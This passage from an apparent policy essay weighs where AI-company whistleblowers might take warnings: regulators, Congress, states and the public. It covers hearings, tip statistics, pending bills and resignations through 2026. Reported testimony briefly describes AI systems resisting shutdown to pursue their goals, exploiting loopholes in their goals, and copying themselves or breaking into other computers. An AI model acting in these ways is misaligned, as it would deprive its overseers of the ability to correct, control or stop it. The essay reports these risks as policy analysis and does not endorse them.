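The SEC has shown limited interest in AI cases so far. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, notes that the agency named AI as a priority for examinations and enforcement but had charged only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman by March 2026. Total whistleblower rewards also fell from over $255 million in fiscal 2024 to about $60 million in 2025. Debevoise suggests stricter scrutiny of claims as one explanation. However, the number of recipients hardly changed, and a single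 $98 million award in 2024 accounts for half of the drop.

| Body | Does it take reports from company staff? | What can it do to a company? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Yes, anonymously and from any country | Demand documents, evaluate a model, fine the developer, restrict a model in the EU | Slow, with few staff |
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | The penalty is small for a large developer |
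| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, about incidents | Nothing directly | A danger must already have become an incident |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | No public channel is apparent | Nothing without the company's agreement | They rely on companies for access |
| SEC | Yes | Demand documents and seek penalties | It covers only securities law |

### Sorting thousands of reports

A body that receives a tip still has to recognize that it is important. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and rewarded 47 people. That ratio, about one in 500, does not measure the share of tips that were useful.

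The SEC pays a reward only after a case ends with penalties of more than $1 million, so most of the 47 probably sent their tips in earlier years. An accurate, useful tip can also earn nothing, for example if the penalty is only $500,000. These figures therefore can't show what share of the tips was worth reading.

The total is also misleading, because two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips and everyone else sent fewer than 11,000. The same two people had sent nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 tips in fiscal 2023, so they account for the entire 36% rise between the two years. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, including about 12,000 from two people. Tips from everyone else therefore did increase that year, to roughly 15,000.

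The SEC's Office of Market Intelligence, whose staff include lawyers, accountants and specialists in market surveillance, sorts through all of these tips. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 estimate that only 30 to 50 people do this work. With that many staff, each person would have had to handle between 500 and 830 tips in fiscal 2024, or two to three every working day. Even without the tips from the two prolific senders, each would have had about one a day, which leaves little time to investigate a complicated tip.

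An AI regulator would probably receive far fewer tips than the SEC, but each could be harder to judge. An SEC analyst can check a claim that a trader manipulated a share price against trading records, but an official told that a model's biological tests were inadequate has to know what adequate tests look like, and few people do. The AI Office reduces the volume by limiting its tool to people with a professional connection to a developer. But it also lets them stay anonymous, so it may struggle to verify that connection.

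The researcher can make sorting easier by writing a report that someone could check in an hour. She could name the model, quote the promise in the safety framework, give the dates of the two schedules, and say which team holds them. An official would then know what to ask for without relying on her judgement. The official would have nothing comparable to request if she sent a forecast that AI will end in catastrophe, so a sensible sorting system would rank it near the bottom, even if it were true.

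No regulator or safety institute appears to have published how many reports it has received from people at AI companies, or what those reports led to. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page explains how to submit a report but gives no count. The SEC lists the most common kinds of allegation it receives, such as market manipulation and fraudulent offerings, and AI is not among them. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised totals of employee reports, and the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised totals of incidents.

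So the case for using the new AI channels still rests on their design. Publishing totals would have little downside for a regulator if the numbers were large enough not to identify anyone, and it would help potential whistleblowers decide whether a report was worth the risk.

### What 30 known whistleblowers did

Evidence from other industries can partly fill this gap. Beri and Baker studied what encourages and deters whistleblowers, using 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 facts about the person, the organisation and what happened. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range. For example, they found retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three more, so they report a rate of 57 to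 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| First report to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| First report to someone outside | 50% |
| Last report to someone outside | At least 83% |
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Damage to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the person's career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
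| Partly or wholly moral motives | At least 87% |

Many people started with internal channels and then moved outwards, which fits the ethical advice to try internal channels first. It also suggests that a regulator will often hear from somebody who has already raised the concern with a manager without success, and who may be frightened or angry at the company. At least a third of the sample seemed to have a grudge, usually alongside a moral motive, but this doesn't make what they said less accurate.

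Among people who spoke up, at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 43% had feared retaliation. Colleagues who knew the same facts and stayed silent may have had stronger doubts.

The wrongdoing was also still going on in 80% of the cases, and where its length was known, it typically lasted about three years. A regulator that takes six months to act could still do a lot of good in such a case. It would be too late to stop one launch, but it could stop a company from shortening its tests of later models.

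The main problem with the study is its sample, which by Beri and Baker's own account includes only whistleblowers who succeeded. If 100 other people had told a regulator about a danger and heard nothing back, none of them would appear in it. The study therefore cannot show how often external reports work, or whether they work better than internal ones.

The bias towards famous cases inflates the figures for external reporting. It probably inflates the rate of retaliation too, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a better story. Beri and Baker think the same bias makes the 13% figure for whistleblowers who sought anonymity too low, because a case is less likely to become famous if nobody knows who the whistleblower was.

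Research without this bias supports their findings on moral motives and the shift towards external recipients, but they offer no similar check on the retaliation figure. With only 30 cases, even an unbiased sample would leave a wide margin of error.

The study also counts reports to regulators and reports to newspapers as external, which makes it less useful to someone choosing between them. Its cases include Chelsea Manning, who went to WikiLeaks, and Thomas Tamm, who spoke to the *New York Times* about government surveillance. So the finding that at least 83% made their last report outside the organisation does not show that 83% ended up with a regulator, let alone that a regulator solved the problem.

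AI companies may also differ from the organisations in the sample, most of which had more than 10,000 employees. If only five people at an AI company knew that the biological tests had been cut, the researcher's managers might guess that she had reported it even if the regulator kept her name secret.

### A whistleblower office for AI

Beri and Baker propose a single office that would receive and investigate reports about the whole AI industry. It would combine functions that existing bodies mostly perform separately. Like the SEC, it would pay people for information and offer them protection. Like the AI Office, it would accept anonymous reports and specialise in AI.

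The first of their ten recommendations is that whistleblowers should receive a large share of any penalty, and that penalties should be high enough to make breaking the law unprofitable. They suggest starting from the SEC's 10 to 30%, and perhaps going higher because people at AI companies may give up very lucrative careers. The reward must stay below the full penalty. Otherwise an employee and a company could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect a larger reward and split the profit.

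The next four recommendations concern whistleblowers' safety. Employers should be forbidden to retaliate, and whistleblowers threatened with violence should have access to witness protection. People should be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and the office should secure its computers against anyone trying to identify those who report. This last precaution seems especially important when the company under investigation builds AI systems that are good at hacking.

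The office would also need enough money and staff to process its tips. It should publicize itself through press releases and compulsory training, and seek public endorsements from officials and industry leaders to build trust. It could also offer an advice service for people who are distressed or unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

Rewards are the most disputed part of the scheme. They might attract false reports, but Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many of them succeed. If officials reject nearly all of them, a company still gains by obeying the law, so the scheme depends on officials being able to tell false reports from true ones. Rewards could also weaken people's moral reasons for speaking up, though experiments on this have produced conflicting results. The 30 cases provide little evidence about rewards, because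 only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

Rewards can also affect whom people tell first. Debevoise points out that the US Department of Justice pays only for information it doesn't already have, which gives an employee a reason to go there before telling her company. The department offsets this by letting a company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint qualify for a presumption against prosecution, even if the whistleblower reached the department first. The SEC may pay more to people who used internal channels and less to those who waited unreasonably long to report, and it reduced eight rewards for delay in fiscal 2025. An AI office could borrow both rules, so that a researcher would lose nothing by giving her company a short, fixed time to respond.

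Because the office would pay rewards as a share of penalties, it would offer the strongest incentive to someone reporting a breach, and none to someone who thinks a lawful test is dangerously short. The advice service could help that second person more, because she mainly needs an expert to tell her in confidence whether she is right. It might be sensible to set up that service first, since it would need far less legal power than the rest of the office and could start before legislators had agreed on which AI practices to punish.

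## The case for telling legislators

When no rule covers a danger, only legislators can fill the gap. For example, if a company's safety framework promises biological tests but doesn't say how long they will last, California's Attorney General can't sue over a one-week test, because the company has broken no promise. Legislators could set a minimum standard for such tests, or give a regulator the power to set one.

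Legislators are also a better audience than a regulator for a forecast of catastrophe, because they can write new rules in response. How much risk a country should accept for faster medical research, for example, is partly a question of values, and voters can remove legislators whose answer they dislike.

Testimony at a public hearing puts a claim on the record under the witness's name and exposes it to questions. Legislators can invite a critic to testify alongside the witness, send written follow-up questions, or call the company's chief executive to reply. A witness who knowingly lies to Congress about something important risks prosecution.

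But passing a law usually takes months or years, which is too slow to stop a launch planned for next week. A researcher also cannot choose to testify, because committees select their witnesses. She would normally start by writing to a committee's staff or to her own representative, and these people may not know enough about AI to tell a serious warning from a mistaken one.

### The Senate hearings of 2023

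In 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law began a series of public hearings on AI. Its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Blumenthal's reason for acting early: "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." He opened the 16 May hearing by playing a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023).

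Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known warning that day: "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). He feared that his industry would cause "significant harm to the world" and called government intervention critical.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, was more specific about remedies, partly because a senator pressed the witnesses for them. *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI* records that John Kennedy of Louisiana asked them to assume that some AI developers might kill everyone, deliberately or not, and to name "two or three reforms" in plain English. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medicines, and a nimble agency to monitor what happened afterwards. Follow-up questions are also useful for drawing out admissions. In written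 answers the next month, *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), he admitted that he saw no immediate way to guarantee that chatbots were safe for teenagers.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which someone can use to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane. The rules for those products depend on what they are for, and she thought the rules for AI should too. She also rejected a six-month pause in development, arguing that "these systems are within our control today". Her approach makes sense for software that decides who gets a loan, but it would offer much less protection against a model that is dangerous inside the company, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

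The hearing on 25 July dealt more directly with catastrophe. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts of whether AI could supply difficult steps in making a biological weapon, including knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

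He based this forecast on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing by two to five times a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. The weakest step in the argument is using that growth to predict a particular skill in biology, which might improve faster or slower. But the period Amodei named ended in July 2026, so senators could now check the forecast by asking him what Anthropic's later tests found.

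Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, used to think that human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) shortened this to between a few years and a couple of decades, and explained how people might lose control of such AI. A system may resist being turned off if it works out that it could not then achieve its goal. Developers cannot foresee every loophole in the goals they set, and usually close one only after a system has exploited it, which could be too late if the system is powerful enough.

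Bengio acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about the most extreme risks, but argued that the size of the possible harm justified precautions. This reasoning is too permissive as a test for revealing company secrets, but it is easier to accept as a reason for legislation, because opponents can debate a bill before it passes and later legislators can repeal it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned of human extinction but would not say when it might happen. He thought general-purpose AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, which are hard to predict (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). To show how hard, he cited Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in a 1933 speech. Leo Szilard read about the speech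 the next morning, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction.

Russell also conceded that nobody knew how to write a rule banning only the systems that threaten human survival. He suggested starting with behaviour testers can recognise, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. A company whose system did this would have to withdraw it from the market. Legislators could adopt such a rule without agreeing on how likely extinction is, so a researcher who brings them a forecast would do well to suggest a similar one.

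| Witness | When the harm could come | Main requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | No date | Heavier government regulation |
| Marcus | Already, for chatbots' influence on what people believe | Safety review before release; a monitoring agency; audits at the companies' expense |
| Montgomery | Already, in high-risk uses such as credit and policing | Rules for each use; impact assessments; telling people when they are dealing with AI |
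| Amodei | Two to three years, for large-scale biological attacks | Tests that models must pass before release; secure chips and models; funding for the science of testing |
| Bengio | As little as a few years, for loss of control | Licences; independent audits; a ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe; a treaty |
| Russell | Hard to predict | A new agency; licences; a mechanism for shutting systems down; withdrawal of unsafe ones |

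The company heads could describe evidence that nobody outside their companies had seen, but they also had products to sell. Their testimony was most convincing where it went against their own interests. Amodei told the senators that strict testing might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

When Altman returned to Congress in May 2025, he put more stress on making sure that ill-considered rules don't slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). That is consistent with wanting good regulation, but anyone can now compare the two appearances and ask him why his emphasis changed.

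Bengio and Russell had no AI company to defend, but they also had no access to companies' unpublished tests. Russell relied on a published experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to show that chatbots might help someone start a pandemic. None of the six witnesses was an ordinary employee who could tell senators about a danger that a company's leaders had left out.

### The insiders' hearing of September 2024

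Blumenthal and Hawley invited people closer to that description on 17 September 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses: Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's nonprofit board; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's responsible AI team.

Some of them had reason to resent the companies. Toner left the board when Altman returned after it had removed him, and Google had dismissed Mitchell. A grievance doesn't make their claims false, and senators can ask the companies for their side.

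*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) focused on the gap between how people inside and outside leading AI companies talked about the technology. An insider is well placed to report this gap. If a company's staff privately expect it to build something dangerous within a few years, legislators should know, even if the staff turn out to be wrong.

William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, told senators that companies were working towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* reports that Saunders thought AGI could be built by about 2027. He also told the senators that a new OpenAI system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological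 threat, and warned that developers might miss such a capability "without rigorous testing".

His most direct accusation, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024), was that "security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI." Senators could have tested this by asking OpenAI for its security records from those years. His predicted date for AGI is harder to check in advance, and his time at OpenAI lends it less support because other people with similar experience expected AGI much later. He had also resigned in February, so his knowledge of the company was seven months old.

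To explain why Congress had not acted, Harris said that the heads of AI companies called for regulation in public while industry lobbyists arrived with "the goal of killing or hobbling every piece of legislation", according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*. The witnesses nonetheless insisted that it was not too late to act, according to Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended.

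All four had already left the companies they described. Current employees have more recent evidence but much more to lose by testifying on camera, so witnesses at public hearings will tend to be people whose information is going out of date.

### Closed meetings and private briefings

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader in 2023, ran much of the Senate's work on AI through nine closed-door AI Insight Forums, where technology executives and other guests talked with senators. Tech Policy Press noted that the first took place the day after one of Blumenthal's public hearings.

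The forums' critics include Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. They had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings and release the materials from his briefings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could assess the executives' claims. The Senate released no comprehensive record. The resulting report emphasised funding for AI and contained little about safeguards.

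Some material from the forums is public. Schumer's website carries *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which Russell prepared for a forum on "doomsday scenarios" that December. But a prepared statement doesn't show who at the forum disagreed with it, or whether a company gave senators a different account.

Hickok and Rotenberg also say the closed format helped defeat AI legislation, because the press and the public had little understanding of the proposals. This is unlikely to be the main reason the bills failed, since Blumenthal's subcommittee held six public hearings on AI in the same two-year Congress and Altman's appearance was covered around the world. The better objection to the forums is that nobody could correct a mistaken or self-serving claim.

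Private briefings are easier to defend when the details are dangerous. Amodei gave the subcommittee his biological findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a fuller briefing in private. Anthropic had already briefed government officials, who he said found the results disquieting. Offering private briefings follows the principle of proportionality, since senators could examine the evidence without publishing hints for would-be attackers. This reason for privacy does not apply to a debate about whether licences would hurt innovation, which involves no dangerous details.

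A researcher could divide her own warning in the same way. She could give a committee's staff the model's answers from the tests in private, and be prepared to say publicly that one week was too short. A private briefing also suits someone who still works at the company and doesn't want to appear on television. But legislators can later deny having heard the warning, so she should give them a short, dated summary and keep a copy.

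### What Congress did afterwards

By 12 September 2023, seven weeks after Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed a framework for AI law. Smith (2023) gave the subcommittee Microsoft's response that day in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*. The two senators also introduced a bill to deny AI companies immunity under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from many lawsuits over what their users post.

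The senators might have proposed much the same thing without hearing the witnesses, whom they had invited because they already wanted to regulate AI. Marcus wrote in *Controlling AI* (2023) that he came away from the May hearing impressed by the senators' "genuine interest and genuine humility", but no comprehensive law resulted.

Hickok and Rotenberg list bills that failed while Schumer was majority leader, despite support from both parties. The bills would have protected elections from deceptive AI, required transparency in political advertising, set safeguards for high-risk systems and protected personal data. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, while Harris blamed lobbyists. The two explanations are plausible and compatible. These bills dealt mostly with harms much easier to picture than human extinction, so legislators are probably even less likely to act on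 a forecast of catastrophe.

Testimony has had at least one small, traceable effect. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, cited Altman's 2023 testimony in the footnotes of a later letter to him. Testimony stays on the record, so legislators can later try to hold a witness to what he said.

The latest attempt to pass a federal AI safety bill failed on 29 September 2026. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. Although we can't tell from one objection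 how the other senators would have voted on the AI bill, it shows how easily one opponent can block a bill when the Senate is about to leave for an election and has little time for debate.

### What the new majorities have promised

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll, more than half of voters considered AI and data centres a major factor in their choice, though many may have been thinking of electricity bills more than dangerous models.

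Oversight is the easiest promise to keep, since a committee can investigate a company without the president's agreement. Democrats have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among many other subjects, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas they would issue. Someone who knows about a breach could tell the committee which documents to demand, just as they could tell a regulator.

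Passing new laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the proposals, the law firm Crowell & Moring sees some openings for cooperation between the parties but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

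| Proposal | Stage | What it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June 2026 | Require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026 | Bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists |
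| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu plans to push for it | Make companies able to shut down their systems; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna reportedly plans to introduce it | Prohibit models capable of improving themselves until safeguards exist; punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards |

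The FRONTIER Act would do the most for a researcher worried about short biological tests. An independent auditor could judge whether one week of testing was enough, and a federal official could stop the launch if the danger was imminent. Khanna's criminal penalties might give employees a good reason to refuse a reckless order, but they might also keep someone silent about a safeguard she had helped disable.

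Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build new ones. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new text might be stronger, but losing the bill's Republican author would make it harder to find those four Republican senators.

It is also unclear which committee researchers should warn. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said whether he supports a proposed joint committee.

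Researchers could contact the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members and chairs from both parties. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and help Congress respond. A caucus is an informal group with no power to demand documents, but its members could pass a credible warning to a committee with that power.

### States and cities

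State legislators may be able to act on a warning sooner than Congress. California already requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and report critical incidents, while Congress is still debating similar duties. More states may follow, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, has just won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent checks.

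States cannot negotiate the treaty that Bengio wanted, and Congress can override their laws. Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in every state. Harris thought this gave them a reason to support a national law, since without one they would "end up tied up in court". Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict, so it would not undo a tougher rule that a researcher had persuaded a state to adopt.

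A city has much less power over how companies develop AI. On 5 October 2026, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had drawn worldwide attention the month before, testified before the New York City Council. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* reports that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He told the council that developers could not stop models from forming their own goals or reliably prevent them from acting on those goals. His evidence included the July attack on Hugging Face.

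Coxon wanted the leading developers to slow down so that scientists could learn to control their models. New York City cannot order a company in San Francisco to slow down, and The Korea Times reported no measure that the council planned in response. The council could set conditions for the AI systems that city agencies buy, such as proof that an outside organisation has tested them, so a witness could ask for that instead.

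## The case for warning the public: resignation statements, open letters and interviews

The strongest reason to warn the public is that people can't refuse a danger they have never heard of. If AI could kill everyone, as some of the people building it believe, then even people who have never used a chatbot face the risk, and nobody asked for their consent. A hospital has to ask patients before it gives them an experimental drug, even when the danger is far smaller. This argument applies most fully to a general forecast. A researcher whose company has shortened its biological tests can instead tell a regulator, who can act on the public's behalf without publicising details of the tests.

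Researchers who forecast a risk of human extinction from AI have no obvious regulator to tell, because no rule limits how much of that risk a company may accept. Legislators could write such a rule, but they are more likely to act on a danger that their voters are asking about. A researcher can publish a forecast in an afternoon without persuading any official to listen.

A public warning also gives other insiders a chance to say whether they agree. A manager who hears a worry in private may not know how many colleagues share it, and outsiders know even less.

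The main weakness of warning the public is that people outside the field can't check a technical claim or postpone a launch. They act through votes, purchases and pressure on officials, all of which take time. Public warnings are therefore much more useful for a danger that is years away than for a launch next week.

### Exit and voice

Many of the best-known public warnings about AI came from people who were resigning. The standard account of their choice is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When someone leaves silently, managers learn that something is wrong but not what. Someone who resigns and publishes her reasons uses both exit and voice.

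Being able to quit can give employees more influence, because managers listen more carefully to people they might lose. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and he was back within days. The dispute was over who should run the company, but it shows how much power AI staff have when they threaten to leave together.

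Resignations can also weaken criticism inside a company. Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, tend to leave first. This is a particular danger at AI companies, where a good safety researcher can easily find another job.

He also saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose product affects everyone. A customer who dislikes one make of car can buy another and forget about the first, but a researcher who quits an AI company still has to live with what its models do. She therefore has a reason to keep trying to change the company from outside.

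Resigning can make a researcher's warning more credible, because she gives up a salary and perhaps shares. She also no longer has to explain why she is building something she thinks could kill people. But she is not entirely free to speak, though readers may assume she is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote that he was "still under confidentiality obligations" from when he joined, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

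A researcher who resigns loses access to new evidence and any say in the next launch, and her team loses someone who would have objected. But she may have had little influence to lose. Hirschman repeated a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who greeted an adviser with doubts about the Vietnam War as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what the adviser would say, so they could let him say it and carry on. A safety researcher who objects to every launch could be ignored in the same way.

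### What people revealed and what they wanted

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away, and that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. People who later made statements on leaving AI companies differed widely in what they disclosed about their employers and what they wanted to change.

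| Who left | What they said about the company | What they wanted to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Little; he was warning about the technology | Companies enlarging AI systems before they know how to control them |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | He had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly | Limits on what employees may say about risks |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | OpenAI's priorities |
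| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | It found it hard to let its values govern its decisions | Nothing specific |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Its advertising plan could exploit what users had confided | The plan to put advertising in ChatGPT |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Senior people privately feared that AI could kill everyone | The race between companies |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic, September 2026 | Coxon's account was "broadly accurate" | The speed of AI development |
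| Josh Engels, Google, September 2026 | "There are no adults in the room" | The speed of AI development |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Its culture was careless | That culture, more than any particular rule |

Most of these people offered a judgement of their company and little that an outsider could check. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, by contrast, led a reporter to the contracts that kept former staff from criticising the company. Within a day of her article, Altman promised that OpenAI would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo had a much smaller audience than Coxon would have, but his complaint concerned a written contract that one company could change by sending a memo. A researcher who wants quick results from publicity is more likely to get them with a problem like that.

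Sharma's letter is the clearest example of a warning that was hard to use. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked it for expressing deep concern about "something". He planned to write and study poetry, so journalists and legislators could not expect him to fill in the details. His own research contained a far more specific warning, and an official could do much more with it than with a statement that the world is in peril. The American Bazaar describes a study in which he found that thousands of conversations a day may distort users' perceptions of reality. Severe cases were rare, but rates were higher for subjects such as relationships and wellness.

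Some researchers leave because of what their company won't publish. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. The American Bazaar says he had reportedly complained in an internal message that the company was becoming more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. If he was right, public statements by departing staff may become more necessary as companies publish fewer uncomfortable findings.

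### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had studied mathematics and worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned on 8 September after four months there. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted anything.

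A researcher who resigned from Anthropic wrote on X about OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he criticized them for different reasons. He thought that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no competitor would be as careful.

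He also claimed that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. This was the closest he came to revealing inside information. It is hard to verify because he did not name the executives, but colleagues could contradict him if it was false.

According to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's translation of the thread, he argued that the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and thought that doing so might require something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

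Forlini (2026) objected in *Fortune* that Coxon alarmed people without telling them what to do. This is a little unfair, since Coxon's thread included recommendations for companies and their researchers. But most people who saw it belonged to neither group, and it gave worried voters nothing to ask their senators for.

In interviews, Coxon narrowed his accusation against Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He told *WIRED* that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, as Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also thought AI did not yet threaten civilisation. These remarks are consistent with his posts if joining the race is itself irresponsible, however carefully a company does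 it. Someone who read only "neither company is acting responsibly" could easily have thought he had caught Anthropic breaking its own rules.

It is unclear whether Coxon had raised his concerns internally. Accounts of his posts and interviews mention no complaint to a manager or a safety committee at either company, and he alleged no breach that a compliance team could have investigated. Anthropic's leaders already knew his main argument, since some of them had publicly asked in July for ways to slow AI down. As he acknowledged, he revealed no secrets, so he did not need to exhaust internal channels before speaking. An internal conversation could still have been useful if, for example, he had asked what evidence would make Anthropic stop training a model, and told the public if nobody had an answer.

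Two colleagues publicly supported him without resigning. One, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

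Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that developers fear their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In his view, companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

I think these replies were more informative than the original posts. Hubinger is responsible for the kind of plan he said did not exist, and he gave a probability and a timeframe. He did this without resigning, which suggests that at least some Anthropic staff can make an alarming forecast in public and keep their jobs.

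A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate and then resigned. Mint reports that Benton and Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google, had announced their departures by that Thursday. Engels told NBC News, "People are trying their best, but there is no one coming ..."

### Why so many people heard him

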